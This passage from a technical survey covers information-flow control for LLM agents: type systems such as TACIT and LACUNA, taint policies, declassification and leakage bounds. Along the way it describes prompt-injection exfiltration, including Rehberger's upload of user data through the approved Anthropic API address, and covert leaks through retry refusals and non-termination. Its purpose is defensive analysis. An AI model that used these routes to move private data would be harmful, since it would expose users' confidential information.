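The absence of leaks is weak evidence by itself. The trials reuse the same ten injections, and even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a true leak rate as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Claude leaked only twice without the types, so there were few leaks for them to prevent. The attacks that Odersky and colleagues describe are attempts to persuade the agent to reveal secrets or to read them directly. None of them tests for a gap in the library, like the file-size trick. The case for TACIT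 therefore depends on whether its type system is sound.

The completion rates are more informative because they show that models can do useful work on text they can't read, such as getting an incident report summarised. But Claude's higher rate with `Classified` probably isn't a benefit of the types. Odersky and colleagues suggest that with plain text, Claude more often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

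They also tested whether models can write this kind of Scala well enough. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, three models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks by writing Scala than by making ordinary tool calls. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the code snippets needed a retry, and those needed fewer than 1.4 retries on average. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five issues. These tests show that models lose little performance by writing Scala. They don't measure how hiding data affects performance, because the τ²-bench tools return ordinary values rather than classified ones.

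For AgentDojo, Odersky and colleagues did hide data, wrapping emails, files, chat messages and reviews in `Classified`. AgentDojo counted only one of 1,926 attacked runs as a successful attack. According to the paper's appendix, the user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and an injection in that hotel's reviews recommended another one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, so AgentDojo's text matching found the other hotel's name. CaMeL's evaluation included the same kind of miscount.

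This version of TACIT seems to be less strict than the basic design. The published signatures for actions such as `sendMoney` and `sendEmail` list no capability, and the agent's instructions warn that any side effect inside a function passed to `map` happens immediately. If such a function can send money or email, hidden data can leak through it, and a payment could go to a false account number in a file. The injections would then have failed mainly because the planner model never read them, as with CaMeL. A strict version would block those leaks, but it would also stop the agent from paying a bill whose details are in a classified file.

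### How much has been proved

The proofs about capture checking cover small model languages rather than Scala itself. *A Mechanized Theory of the Box Calculus* (2023) reported that one early version had a complete computer-checked proof but other versions did not yet.

The current checker is based on a newer model language, introduced in *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves in Lean that programs that pass the check don't get stuck, and that capabilities can't escape the block that created them. The proof mattered because earlier attempts to track capabilities inside data structures such as lists had several soundness errors. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the model to different kinds of capability and proves in Lean, among other results, that types correctly predict what a program's values can capture.

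Mutable data is harder to handle. The main result is from Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), who proved in Lean, in *System Capybara*, that a program with only read-only rights leaves all existing memory unchanged. `Classified` needs a very similar guarantee, because a function that could change an outside variable could leak the secret through it. But their model leaves out classes and exceptions, both of which matter in TACIT, and they don't formally connect the model to the compiler.

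Nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides what TACIT needs. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a further soundness argument. A full proof would have to show termination-insensitive noninterference, with the planner model as the observer and the classified data as the secret. It must also cover the library as well as the language, since the types alone don't prevent the file-size trick.

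The implementation is also still changing. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as experimental but "quite mature", and says it should become stable soon. Separation checking, which controls when two parts of a program may share mutable data, is less settled. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) lists separation checking, safe mode and a third extension for mutable data among the additions needed to track every effect and change. At the time of VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* (2026), safe mode was available only in nightly builds of the compiler.

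TACIT therefore has more formal support than CaMeL, but less than LLMbda with its proof of noninterference.

### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds the model call into the program. A programmer can write `agent("apply the discount")` anywhere the program needs a value. When execution reaches that point, the model receives the request, the type of the expected result, the surrounding code and a list of the available variables. It replies with Scala code, which the compiler checks as if a programmer had typed it there. The program runs the code only if it passes this check. Otherwise the model gets the errors and tries again.

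LACUNA accepts or rejects each fragment as a whole. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes a line that subtracts 50 from a balance, followed by a line that returns text where the program needs a number. Python would change the balance before reaching the error, but LACUNA runs neither line. This protection covers one fragment at a time, so if a fragment sends a message and then makes a nested request that fails, the message has still gone out.

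With capture checking on, a fragment can use only the capabilities available where the request appears. If the program provides a file reader there but no network access, the fragment can't send what it reads. Zhao and colleagues recommend safe mode as well, because without it a fragment can get around this limit through reflection or by starting another program.

LACUNA can also make a request from inside `map`, where a trusted local model can read the secret before it writes any code:

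```
record.map(r => local.agent("Find the rule for this record and apply it"))
```

In TACIT, the planner model has to write the function passed to `map` without knowing what the record contains, whereas here the local model can adapt the code to the record. It may copy the salary into the code as a constant, but the code runs inside a pure function and its result stays classified. The container gives the same protection that SPA and LLMbda provide by running code under the label of whatever its author had read. It also has to keep exceptions from escaping, because a failed request produces an exception containing the compiler's messages, which could include the secret.

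Zhao and colleagues ran LACUNA on AgentDojo and compared it with the published results for CaMeL and TACIT:

| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
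| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini, LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

The percentages are the shares of tasks completed. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's results comparable to CaMeL's, which overstates TACIT's results with o4-mini on the workspace and Slack tasks. LACUNA completed slightly more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight comparisons, but eight attacks succeeded against it in 1,898 runs. Zhao and colleagues explain that the types can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a right that the task needs. An agent that has to pay bills must hold the right to make payments, and the type of that right doesn't determine who should get the money. Neither LACUNA nor TACIT has labels for trust, so they limit the damage from a hijacked model but can't detect that untrusted text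 influenced it.

LACUNA's results on τ²-bench were worse than TACIT's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of this model's fragments on the retail tasks, and 89% of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fragments on the telecom tasks. The check keeps faulty fragments from running, but a model that can't write valid Scala gets little done.

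### Other languages

Odersky and colleagues describe Scala 3 as the only production-ready language whose types track capabilities. To support the same approach, another language would need capabilities that code can't forge, types that list them, and a way to require that a given piece of code holds none.

Haskell's types already separate pure functions from those with side effects, so a Haskell version of `Classified` could easily require pure functions. But Haskell has no built-in capabilities, so a library would have to use types to encode each separate right, such as the right to read one folder but not another.

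Rust enforces its limits on changing objects throughout the program. In their paper on System Capybara, Xu and colleagues give the example of a function that prints a list's length. Rust won't let the program add to the list between two calls to that function, even though doing so is safe when the steps run in order. Scala's checker accepts this sequence and rejects the program only if it tries to print and add at the same time. For protecting secrets, the more important difference is that Rust's function types don't list rights such as network access.

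VirtusLab suggests compiling Rust to WebAssembly, a format in which a program can reach files and networks only through functions that its host supplies. This sandbox confines the program as a whole while it runs. It can't stop a leak by an agent that needs both to read a confidential file and to contact a cloud model, because it doesn't check whether the text the agent sends to the model came from the file.

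## Who decides what counts as a source, a sink or a permitted release?

Before any of these checks can run, somebody has to list the sources and sinks and set a ceiling for each sink. A soundness proof takes that list as given, so a sound checker can approve a program that leaks if the list is wrong.

Suppose a programmer adds a line to a payroll script to help with debugging:

```
name, salary = read_record(employee_id)
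trace("read " + name + ": " + salary)
post(benefits_site, "done")
```

`trace` sends its text to a hosted logging service where the benefits firm's staff have accounts. If the list of sinks contains only `log` and `post`, the checker treats `trace` as an ordinary function and approves the script. The proof of noninterference still holds, because it covers only Out(*P*, *m*), the outputs that are public according to the list, and here the only such output is the word "done", whatever the salary is. The firm can still read the salary, because Out(*P*, *m*) doesn't include the text that `trace` sends.

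Adding `trace` to the list doesn't help if its ceiling is wrong. A developer may have set the ceiling to {name, salary} when only payroll staff could read the service, and an administrator may have later given the firm an account. The script and the list haven't changed, so the checker approves the script again. Data can also leak if the list is missing a source. For example, if it omits a function that reads bonuses, every bonus starts with the label {} and the checker lets it go anywhere.

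### Lists in working tools

CodeQL comes with hand-written lists of sources and sinks for more than 360 Java library modules, but they still have gaps. CodeQL missed a flaw in cron-utils, a library for handling job schedules, because the lists lacked the necessary entries (Li, Dutta and Naik, *IRIS*, 2024). The library put a user's text into an error message and passed the message to a validation method that interprets parts of it as code, so an attacker could run commands on the server.

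Lists of secrets can be cruder. According to *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023), CodeQL's check for secrets in logs finds its sources by matching variable names against hand-written patterns, so it may miss a password stored in a variable called `x` instead of `password`. When a model writes the code, the names it chooses therefore affect which secrets the check tracks.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a complete list can help. The researchers ran CodeQL on projects with 50 known memory leaks, where the functions that allocate and release memory act much like sources and sinks. CodeQL found three of the leaks with its standard lists and 28 when the researchers supplied each project's own allocation and release functions. It missed the other 22 mainly because its built-in queries don't follow memory that a program stores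 inside a larger object.

### Tools, commands and hosts

An agent has far fewer tools than a Java library has methods, so a complete list is easier to make. SPA's plans can use only installed tools, and TACIT's agents can reach files, processes and the network only through its library. Labelling each tool correctly is harder than listing them all.

Many tools come from third parties. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, gives each tool a name, a description and a format for its arguments. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, point out that the protocol provides no formal guarantee. Suppose a payroll agent uses an outside tool called `format_table`. The description mentions only formatting, so a developer doesn't list the tool as a sink. If the tool runs on the provider's server, every salary table it formats leaves the company.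 The provider can also change the tool after the developer has labelled it. Until somebody has checked what an outside tool does, a safe default is to treat it as a sink with the ceiling {} and as a source of untrusted data, although this rules out many tools for confidential work.

The language model may also belong on the list of sinks. The join rule treats a model call as a function that returns a reply, but a call to a hosted model also sends the prompt to the company that runs it. Odersky and colleagues avoid this in TACIT by letting only a separate trusted model read classified text. A developer who trusts the cloud provider could instead give the hosted model call a higher ceiling, and the checker would accept it.

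A shell command such as `run("backup.sh")` starts a separate program outside the checked language, and the checker has only the text of the command. To stay sound, the checker would have to assume that the program sends everything it can read everywhere it can reach. Developers more often write rules that allow some commands and block others, which Odersky and colleagues consider too coarse for policies that depend on context. In TACIT, starting a process requires a capability, so a function inside `map` can't do it. But if code outside `map` could run a command that prints files, it could read a classified file as plain text. The library's author therefore has to decide which commands are safe.

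A network address can also be too coarse a description of a sink. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found an example in 2025 and described it in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Anthropic's assistant Claude can run code in a sandbox, and by default this code could contact only a short list of approved addresses, mainly for downloading software packages. The list also included the address of Anthropic's API, which all customers share and which offers file storage through the Files API. Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network rule didn't block the upload, because the data went to an approved address.

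The rule set a single ceiling for the whole address, but it needed one for the user's own account and a lower one for all other accounts. Any host that stores data for many customers can cause the same problem, and Rehberger thought other addresses on the list might allow similar attacks.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On 30 October 2025, it reversed that decision and confirmed that such flaws are in scope for reporting. Anthropic also advises users to monitor Claude or disable its access, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. The change Anthropic announced was to how it handles reports, while Rehberger had suggested a technical fix that would let Claude communicate from the sandbox only with the logged-in user's account. In January 2026, Willison reported in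 *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security company PromptArmor had used the same approved address to get files out of another Anthropic product.

### What a program may release

Even a perfect list of sources and sinks isn't a complete policy, because most useful programs have to release something. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, give the example of publishing the average salary from a secret database. The average depends on every salary, so noninterference forbids publishing it. The programmer has to declassify it:

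```
post(benefits_site, declassify(average(salaries)))
```

A checker could simply replace the label {salary} with {} wherever `declassify` appears. But a program could then copy Ann's salary over everybody else's before taking the average, and the result would be Ann's salary. A property called delimited release, due to Sabelfeld and Myers, rules this out. Let *e* be the expression that the policy allows the program to release, and let *e*(*m*) be its value in the starting state *m*. The program satisfies delimited release if

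Out(*P*, *m₁*) = Out(*P*, *m₂*)

for any two starting states that agree on all public inputs and have *e*(*m₁*) = *e*(*m₂*).

Suppose Ann earns 120,000 and Ben and Cal earn 90,000 each. In a second starting state, Ann and Ben have swapped salaries. The average is 100,000 in both states, so the program that posts the average gives the same output both times. The program that copies Ann's salary posts 120,000 in the first state and 90,000 in the second, so it violates the property.

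Delimited release can permit more than the policy writer intended. Suppose a policy lets a program release a scrambled version of each employee number, and no two numbers scramble to the same value. Any two states that agree on the scrambled value then also agree on the number, so the definition lets the program release the number itself, however hard the scrambling is to undo. Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same problem with encrypted data and hashed passwords.

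It also restricts only what a program releases. Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by four questions, and a policy that leaves one of them open can allow a leak. For the average salary, the answers might be:

| Question | Possible rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What may the program release? | The average over all staff | The program posts one person's salary as an "average" |
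| Who controls the release? | The payroll manager | An outsider's email picks a group with one member |
| Where in the program may it happen? | In the monthly report function | A line that a model adds elsewhere releases the figure |
| When may it happen? | After the manager signs off the accounts | The firm gets the figure early |

Control over the release matters especially for agents, because a prompt injection may be able to trigger or steer a release that the policy permits. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may reveal up to four digits of a card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, a few purchases reveal the whole number. A condition called robust declassification requires that an attacker who can influence the program learns no more than one who only watches it. For the average salary, a checker could enforce this by requiring a trusted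 label on both the choice of group and the decision to publish.

Odersky and colleagues use TACIT's types to restrict who can release classified data. In their general design, a method called `reveal` takes a value out of its `Classified` container, but only code with a special permission can use it. The agent doesn't have this permission, though a user with the right clearance could.

### Endorsement in LLMbda

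Integrity rules need exceptions too. An agent that pays a bill has to act on an account number from an outside document, so at some point the program must endorse the number. LLMbda has an explicit `endorse` construct for this. Garby and colleagues split each label into a trust part and a secrecy part. If a value has the label ⟨*i*, *s*⟩ and the program endorses it to trust level *i′*, the result has the label

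*pc* ⊔ ⟨*i′*, *s*⟩.

Endorsement leaves the secrecy part *s* unchanged. Suppose an email from Ann is untrusted and contains her salary. After endorsement, the agent can pass the text to a payroll tool that requires trusted data, but still can't post it to the benefits firm. Because of the join with the program-counter label *pc*, a value endorsed inside a branch that depends on untrusted data stays untrusted.

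In one of the paper's examples, a quarantined model sorts an email into a category, and the agent uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The program maps the model's answer to one of a fixed set of words, then endorses the result. Someone who controls the email can influence which of these words the agent uses, but can't put any other text in the subject line.

Garby and colleagues' second theorem shows that endorsement can't weaken the secrecy guarantee. It applies to an observer who can see data at every trust level, so that only the secrecy part of a label can hide anything. For this observer, the paper's probabilistic noninterference property holds for every program, including programs that endorse data. Changing the secrets doesn't affect what the observer sees, except possibly how often runs finish. This holds whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and however the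 program endorses them.

The theorem requires the two parts of the label to be independent. If a developer put the salary category in the trust part by mistake, `endorse` could remove it, and the theorem would give no protection. Swapping the roles of the two parts turns `endorse` into a declassification construct, and the theorem then protects trust instead of secrecy. Each version relaxes only one part, so neither covers an agent that must both release secrets and act on outside data.

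The theorem doesn't protect trust, so a bad endorsement can still let an attacker in, as in the two successful attacks on Randori. Randori's planner model writes the endorsements, so it decides which outside data to trust before it has read any. Garby and colleagues describe two possible restrictions. A program could endorse only values from a small fixed set, or the language could prevent endorsed code from creating code that endorses more data.

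### Policies from developers and users

CaMeL requires developers to write a policy function for each tool. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools would have duplicated and inconsistent rules and no central audit. They suggest a dedicated policy language with rules that several tools can share. Developers usually understand their tools well, but they often can't know who should be allowed to read a particular user's contract.

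Users are more likely to know, and many agents ask them to approve risky actions. An approval is a form of declassification that settles who releases the data and when, but the user may not know what the release reveals. If an agent asks to send "We're closed on Friday" to the benefits firm, the user can read the message but can't tell whether Ann's salary influenced it. Frequent requests also cause confirmation fatigue. A check before the run could help by listing every release in a plan, with the label of the data involved, and asking the user about all of them at once.

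### Lists written by a model

A language model has seen many libraries in use, so it can draft a list of sources and sinks much faster than a person. Li, Dutta and Naik's system, IRIS, does this for CodeQL, one type of vulnerability at a time:

1. CodeQL extracts the outside library functions that a project calls, as well as the parameters of the project's own public functions.
2. A model picks out the likely sources and sinks, using names, type signatures and any available documentation.
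3. CodeQL searches for paths from the model's sources to its sinks.
4. The model reads the code around each path and discards the paths it considers harmless.

The researchers tested IRIS on 120 Java projects, each with one known vulnerability. CodeQL found 27 of the vulnerabilities with its own lists of sources and sinks, while IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. Replacing GPT-4's sinks with CodeQL's lowered IRIS's total to 36, and replacing only its sources lowered the total to 24.

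On average, 84.82% of the paths IRIS reported were false alarms, compared with 90.03% for CodeQL. The true rates are probably lower, because the researchers counted every path that missed the known vulnerability as false. When they inspected 50 of IRIS's alarms by hand, 27 showed a possible route for an attack.

GPT-4 identified 87.11% of the sinks on CodeQL's lists. That is good for a first draft, but the model missed about one in eight of the sinks that people had already catalogued. IRIS also replaced CodeQL's lists with the model's instead of combining the two.

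Li, Jiang and colleagues later ran IRIS on 105 vulnerabilities from the same collection, with GPT-4 and with the much newer GPT-5.4. They also tested Codex and Claude Code, two general coding agents that inspected the projects without a specialised analysis pipeline. Adding up their results for the four types of vulnerability gives:

| Tool | Vulnerabilities found (of 105) | Warnings | Correct warnings |
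|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 17 | 211 | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 | 51% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 | 30% |

With the newer model, IRIS raised fewer false alarms but also found ten fewer vulnerabilities. The coding agents did much better, though part of their lead may come from memorization, since the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training data ended.

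On recent versions of 12 Java projects, IRIS with GPT-4 raised an average of 232 warnings per project, and 97.80% of those sampled were false. Codex judged which warnings were false, including its own, but people who checked a sample of its verdicts found 94% correct. Long lists of sources and sinks also slow the analysis, and *QLCoder* (2025) found that some IRIS queries contained so many that they ran out of memory.

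A more accurate model would improve these figures, but it still couldn't prove its list complete. An algorithm can check a guessed flow summary against the code, but the code doesn't show whether the benefits firm can read a logging service, because that depends on who has an account there. Kishor and colleagues leave the choice of sources and sinks to the user. If a model makes that choice, a sound checker proves only that no data flows from the model's listed sources to its listed sinks, so the model becomes part of the trusted base.

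IRIS gives even less assurance than that, because the model can discard a real leak in the last step. IRIS also uses the project's own documentation to label parameters, so a hostile author might be able to write documentation that makes a source look harmless.

A model can still help with the list without weakening the guarantee, provided it may only add restrictions to what people wrote, and may not remove any or permit any releases. Adding a source or a sink, or lowering a ceiling, can only make a checker reject more programs. The model's mistakes can therefore cause false alarms, but they can't make the checker approve a program it would otherwise have rejected.

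### The rest of the trusted base

Even with a correct policy, the guarantee depends on the checker, the compiler or interpreter, the tools, and the agent framework (the software that turns a model's replies into actions). Moon and Varshney verified a small framework called PocketFlow in Dafny, the language Soteria uses to verify plans.

Their proof treats the model as a method with no body that can return any action the framework's interface allows. Dafny has to prove that the framework follows the policy for every possible sequence of actions, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model is competent, well-intentioned or under an attacker's control. The proof uses an abstract state machine that defines safe behaviour and a separate description of how the framework operates. Dafny verifies that every step in that description corresponds to a step the state machine permits.

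After the proof, the trusted base still contains:

- the policy itself
- the definitions that connect the two descriptions
- the assumption that every outside effect goes through the framework's interface
- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- a small piece of code that passes the model's actions to the framework

LLMbda's verified interpreter has a similar boundary. The proof that it behaves as specified doesn't cover the code that sends a conversation to the model's provider, and assumes that the model's replies follow fixed probabilities.

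Moon and Varshney's policies can restrict the agent's actions and their arguments, as well as the framework's state. They can express a rule such as "contact only approved hosts", but a framework verified against that rule would have allowed the upload that Rehberger found. If the permitted actions include shell commands, the proof covers the decision to start a command but not what the command does.

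Moon and Varshney also used language models to write the specification and the proof. Dafny can check the proof, but it can't determine whether the specification forbids the right things. To prevent specifications that are true by construction, they limited the information given to the models for deriving the safety properties. They also added tests to reject specifications that rule nothing out. A specification could pass these tests and still omit the logging service that the benefits firm can read.

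## How much can still leak from a program that passes?

A program can leak information even when the checker is sound and the policy is right, because the proof covers only the outputs that its assumed observer can see. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. Suppose a customer gives confidential figures to a tax service. The service could save them in a file that the service's owner reads later, or encode them in the bill. It could also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, so that another program running there can work out the figures from the slowdowns.

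Lampson called the last method a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information. In his lecture slides, Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls such a channel a side channel if an attacker only watches it, for instance by timing a computation that uses a secret key.

A taint checker can cover the file and the bill if both are on its list of sinks, but it has no label for the load on the machine. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. However, it is often possible to calculate the most that a known channel can carry.

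### Measuring a leak in bits

Noninterference only distinguishes programs that leak nothing from programs that leak something. To measure how much a program leaks, let *X* be the secret and *Y* what the observer sees. The older measure uses Shannon entropy,

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

which is 10 bits for a secret with 1,024 equally likely values. The leakage is *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average entropy that remains once the observer has seen the output.

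Smith argued in 2009 that this measure can badly understate the risk that somebody guesses the secret in one try, and proposed a measure based on that risk. The vulnerability *V*(*X*) is the probability of the most likely value, and *V*(*X*|*Y*) is the average chance of a correct guess after seeing the output. Min-entropy is log₂(1/*V*(*X*)), and the leakage is the drop in min-entropy:

log₂(*V*(*X*|*Y*) / *V*(*X*)).

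Each bit of this leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess. For example, a truthful yes-or-no answer about a secret with ten equally likely values raises the chance from 10% to 20%.

*Quantitative security*, a 2025 set of course slides from Aarhus University, reproduces two programs that Smith used to compare the measures. For a smaller version, suppose a pay scale has 1,024 steps, numbered from 0, and Ann is equally likely to be on any of them. Script A posts her step if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise posts "other". Script B posts the remainder when her step is divided by 4.

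| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | 129 | 4 |
| Shannon leakage | 1.42 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of guessing the step afterwards | 12.6% | 0.4% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 7.01 bits | 2 bits |

Script B leaks more by Shannon's measure, although script A reveals the exact step one time in eight. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) cites Smith's examples as evidence that Shannon-style measures can't establish whether a leak is damaging.

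Min-entropy can also give nearly the same score to two scripts that expose people very differently. A script that posts Ann's step rounded down to a multiple of 8 leaks 7 bits, almost the same as script A. But it always leaves eight possible steps, whereas script A exposes some employees completely and reveals little about the rest.

If a program is deterministic and all values of the secret are equally likely, its leakage under Smith's measure is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For other programs and secrets, this figure is still an upper limit, because each possible output can add at most *V*(*X*) to the chance of a correct guess. An analyst can therefore bound a leak by counting the different things an observer could see.

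The number of bits doesn't measure how much harm a leak does. A single bit can reveal whether Ann is about to lose her job.

### Leaking by stopping

Termination-insensitive noninterference ignores what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. Askarov and colleagues showed how a program that produces output as it runs can use this gap to leak a whole secret. In payroll terms:

```
for guess in 0 to 1000000:
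    log(guess)
    if salary == guess:
        loop forever
```

A Denning-style checker accepts this program because the numbers it logs come from a public counter, and the branch that depends on the salary neither assigns nor logs anything. But the last number in the log is the salary. Jif and FlowCaml, two languages with built-in flow checking, accept programs like this, as does the SPARK Examiner, an older checker for SPARK. The program can also crash instead of looping forever, for example by calling a function that calls itself until memory runs out.

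Askarov and colleagues also proved that a program with this property can't leak a secret much faster. The salary can't change the value of the next output, so the program can only produce that output or produce nothing more. An observer who sees up to *t* outputs can distinguish at most *t* + 1 cases, which limits the leak to log₂(*t* + 1) bits. A thousand log entries can leak just under 10 bits, and a million just under 20. A program must be able to produce at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs to reveal every possible *N*-bit secret with certainty.

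This limit protects encryption keys much better than salaries. In a test on a 3 GHz machine, a program leaked a 32-bit number in under 6 seconds. Askarov and colleagues estimated from this that a credit card number with 15 significant digits would take about 18.5 days to leak, and they considered leaking a 128-bit key infeasible. At the same speed, a salary below a million would take less than two milliseconds. But the test program wrote each number to shared memory, which is much faster than writing to a log or calling an agent's tools. An agent that used tool calls to count to 120,000 would take a long time, and somebody would probably notice.

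### A limit for programs that call models

From their probabilistic noninterference theorem for LLMbda, Garby and colleagues derived a limit on how much a program that calls a model can leak. As before, let *μ₀*(*q*) and *μ₁*(*q*) be the probabilities that a run finishes with visible result *q* when the salary is low and when it is high. The statistical distance between them is

Δ(*μ₀*, *μ₁*) = ½ Σ |*μ₀*(*q*) − *μ₁*(*q*)|.

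If *d₀* and *d₁* are the probabilities that the two runs don't finish, then

Δ(*μ₀*, *μ₁*) ≤ (*d₀* + *d₁*) / 2.

The proof uses the function *ω* in their theorem, which is at least as large as both *μ₀* and *μ₁* for every result and has a total of at most 1. Summed over all results, *ω* exceeds *μ₀* by at most *d₀* and *μ₁* by at most *d₁*. So *μ₀* and *μ₁* differ by at most *d₀* + *d₁* in total, and the distance between them is at most half of that.

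If 2% of runs with the low salary and 4% of runs with the high one fail to finish, the distance is at most 0.03, counting only the results of finished runs. If the observer can also tell when a run has failed, the limit rises to the larger of the two failure probabilities, 0.04. If the two salaries are equally likely, someone guessing which one Ann has would then be right at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

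The limit is useful only for programs that rarely fail. If a strict policy stops half of all runs, the distance could be as high as 0.5. The limit also applies only to the final result of a single run, so it doesn't bound what somebody can learn by running the program repeatedly.

### Repeating the run

CaMeL's retry loop can leak a secret one bit at a time through repeated refusals. Garby and colleagues explain that the loop is ordinary Python code outside the monitor, so no label records what each refusal reveals.

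Suppose an attacker can have an agent run a series of plans. Each plan tests one binary digit of Ann's salary and tries something forbidden only if that digit is 1. A salary below 131,072 has at most 17 binary digits, so 17 plans can reveal it. The program that counts in the log would need about 120,000 entries to reveal a salary of 120,000. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, which may make the attack harder, but there is no formal guarantee of how much this helps.

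In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld tried this kind of attack on a program that Jif had certified. The program leaked about one bit per second on an ordinary desktop computer, fast enough to reveal a credit card number within a minute.

An attacker who runs a program repeatedly on the same secret learns something new only if they can change the test between runs. Birgisson and Sabelfeld therefore label each value for both secrecy and trust. Their type system rejects a program if data that is both secret and under the attacker's control can affect whether it finishes. A program that passes can leak at most one bit through termination, however many times the attacker runs it.

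An agent that rewrites its plan after each failure also changes the test each time. To apply the same rule to such an agent, a checker would have to treat the new plan as attacker-controlled whenever an attacker might have influenced it. LLMbda instead avoids the leak by keeping the retry loop inside the program whose labels it tracks.

### What a refusal before the run reveals

A static checker's verdict doesn't depend on secret values, so an attacker can submit a thousand plans and learn nothing about Ann's salary from which ones fail. The checker can also explain each rejection in detail without revealing secret values.

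This is no longer true if the labels depend on a secret. Suppose a company labels an employee's folder {disciplinary} only if it contains a formal warning. A plan that sends a summary of the folder to the employee's manager might pass for most employees but fail for Ann, which would reveal that she has had a warning. The company can prevent this by giving every folder the same label.

A refusal can also leak information about a secret if the plan's author has seen it. A planner model that has read Ann's record could submit an acceptable plan if she is senior and an unacceptable one if she isn't. Anyone who learned the verdict would then learn her pay band. SPA reduces this risk by hiding stored values from its planner model.

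A language model's own refusal may reveal more than a checker's. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) notes that a model may word its refusal differently depending on whether it has the requested information. An attacker who compares refusals could learn that a document exists without seeing any of it.

### Permitted small answers

FIDES has an optional exemption for small answers. To support it, Costa and colleagues add a type to each label, ranked from yes-or-no values at the bottom, through fixed lists of options, to free text at the top. A policy can then let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer that a quarantined model has taken from an untrusted email, because the email's author can influence the action by at most one bit. By the same reasoning, a policy can allow the release of a small answer drawn from secret data. Costa and colleagues left the exemption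 off in their evaluation.

An answer with *n* possible values can carry at most log₂ *n* bits. If a model writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, for a total of about 1,660 bits.

| Permitted answer | Most it can carry in one run | Most over 1,000 runs | Fewest runs to reveal a 17-bit salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 1,000 bits | 17 |
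| One of eight values | 3 bits | 3,000 bits | 6 |
| 100 tokens of free text | about 1,660 bits | about 1.66 million bits | 1 |

Restricting an answer to eight values greatly reduces what one run can leak, but 554 such answers can carry more than the 100 tokens of text. An honest agent will usually leak much less than the table allows, particularly if it asks the same question about the same record each time. The limits matter when an attacker can choose the questions or controls the model that answers them.

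To enforce a limit on leakage over many runs, a system has to keep a running total of the bits leaked, and the types in FIDES's labels don't provide one. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, even though the two labelled answers can together carry two bits.

Counting bits is even less helpful for integrity. If an agent asks a quarantined model whether to pay an invoice, whoever wrote the invoice needs to control only one bit, the yes-or-no answer, to get the money. Judging an exemption by the worst answer it permits is safer. If an attacker can only choose among eight harmless subject lines for an email, the exemption is reasonable.

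*L3M* (2026) presents a runtime for agents that extend and improve themselves, and includes a design for tracking how much they could leak. The system measures how much secret data of each kind an agent reads. It counts the full length of each outgoing request against every label the agent holds, because the agent could hide a secret in any part of the request. An agent can't leak more data of a given kind than it has read. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about the secret it came from.

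Counting every byte would quickly use up a small budget, so the design also lets agents communicate through menus. For the payroll office, an agent with no access to secrets could draft eight notices, and a second agent that had read Ann's record could reply with the number of the notice to send. That reply would carry at most 3 bits, however much the second agent had read. If the second agent wrote the notices itself, their full text would count. The limit holds only if every route out of the agent goes through the meter.

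### Measurements on language models

Little work from 2025 and 2026 sets limits of this kind for whole agents. Most of the quantitative research measures how much a model gives away in particular attacks. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a minimum number of queries for an attacker who wants to keep the error rate down to *ε*:

*N* = log(1/*ε*) / *I*,

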